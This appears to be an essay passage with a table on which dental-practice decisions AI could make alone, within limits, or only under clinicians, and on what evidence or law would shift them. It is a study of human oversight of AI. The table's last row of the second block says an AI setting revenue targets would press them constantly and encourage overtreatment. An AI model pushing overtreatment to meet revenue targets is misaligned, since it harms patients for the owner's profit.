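|---|---|---|---|
| Whether insurance is valid: staff can correct errors | Which visits to move when an assistant is sick: most can wait, and a dentist lists those that can't | Whether to take new X-rays: the need depends on an examination | How to numb the tooth and who injects: someone must place the needle and handle a reaction |
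| Which gloves to buy: a spending limit caps the loss | When to see a caller in pain: fixed warning signs go straight to a dentist | Whether a dark patch is decay: software misses decay and marks sound teeth | When to stop drilling: the answer depends on touch |
| Whether to open on Saturdays: the main risk is to the owner's money | Whom to see first: delays are short, and urgent patients keep priority | Filling or crown: drilling is permanent, and the patient must agree | Monthly revenue: a target encourages overtreatment, and an AI would press it constantly |
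| | Which billing code fits: a sample can expose errors and upcoding | Whether an odd blood result needs a call today: a missed danger could kill | Whether to dismiss a patient: treatment may be unfinished, and the owner has a conflict |
| | Whether to renew blood-pressure tablets: the diagnosis is known and the questions are fixed | Whether to refer a mouth ulcer: someone must examine it, and delay can let cancer spread | |
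| | What uninsured patients pay: the owner sets a range | How long a cleaning lasts: the hygienist knows who needs longer | |
| | | Whether to hire a second hygienist: a clinician should judge clinical skill | |

Decisions in the left-hand column should move to a licensed person if they start to affect care. Wrong insurance estimates might lead patients to cancel treatment, cheap gloves might tear, and opening on Saturdays might leave no dentist on duty on Wednesdays. An owner may also keep any of these decisions simply because it is her business.

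Among the decisions AI could make within limits, prescription renewals could need less auditing once hospital records for several thousand patients showed no more harm after them than after doctors' own renewals. A practice could test the telephone agent by having actors call about a swollen jaw. If the agent missed the urgency of even one call in 100, it should go back to proposing times for a person to approve. Rescheduling and queue order could have less human oversight after some months in which no urgent patient lost a place, or more if the same group of patients kept waiting longest. Billing codes should have more oversight if bills rose while patients' conditions stayed the same, and pricing should have more if patients began refusing treatment they needed.

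Decisions about treating decay could leave the third column only if a trial followed patients for years and found that their teeth did as well when software decided. For X-rays, a trial would have to show that AI found as much disease with no more images. Similar evidence could improve the proposal for a filling or a crown, but the patient would still choose. If an AI's readings of ulcer photographs matched biopsy results, it could refer patients directly, since an unnecessary referral usually does less harm than a missed cancer. With blood results, the AI could first be allowed to raise an alarm, and only much later to decide that no call is needed. Decisions about visit length could move left if audits found complete gum charts and few overruns. Hiring could move only if the hygienists an AI chose did at least as well with patients as those chosen by people, and applicants might still reasonably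 want to meet their employer.

Robots would need known failure rates across thousands of patients before they could give injections or drill, and a trained person would have to be ready to take over. Accuracy studies would not answer the objection to AI setting revenue targets or deciding dismissals, because that objection is about who profits. Paying dentists salaries and having an independent clinician decide dismissals would address it more than better software could.

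Present law is stricter than the table on some decisions. AI can renew blood-pressure tablets on its own authority in Utah only because the state has waived its licensing rule. A medical practice in California that let AI decide that a caller's symptoms could wait would probably break AB 1979 from January 2027. Investors in California may not take over billing codes, with or without AI. The law is looser on other decisions. In most states a dentist who owns her practice may set her own revenue target, and she doesn't need a second opinion before recommending a $2,500 crown.
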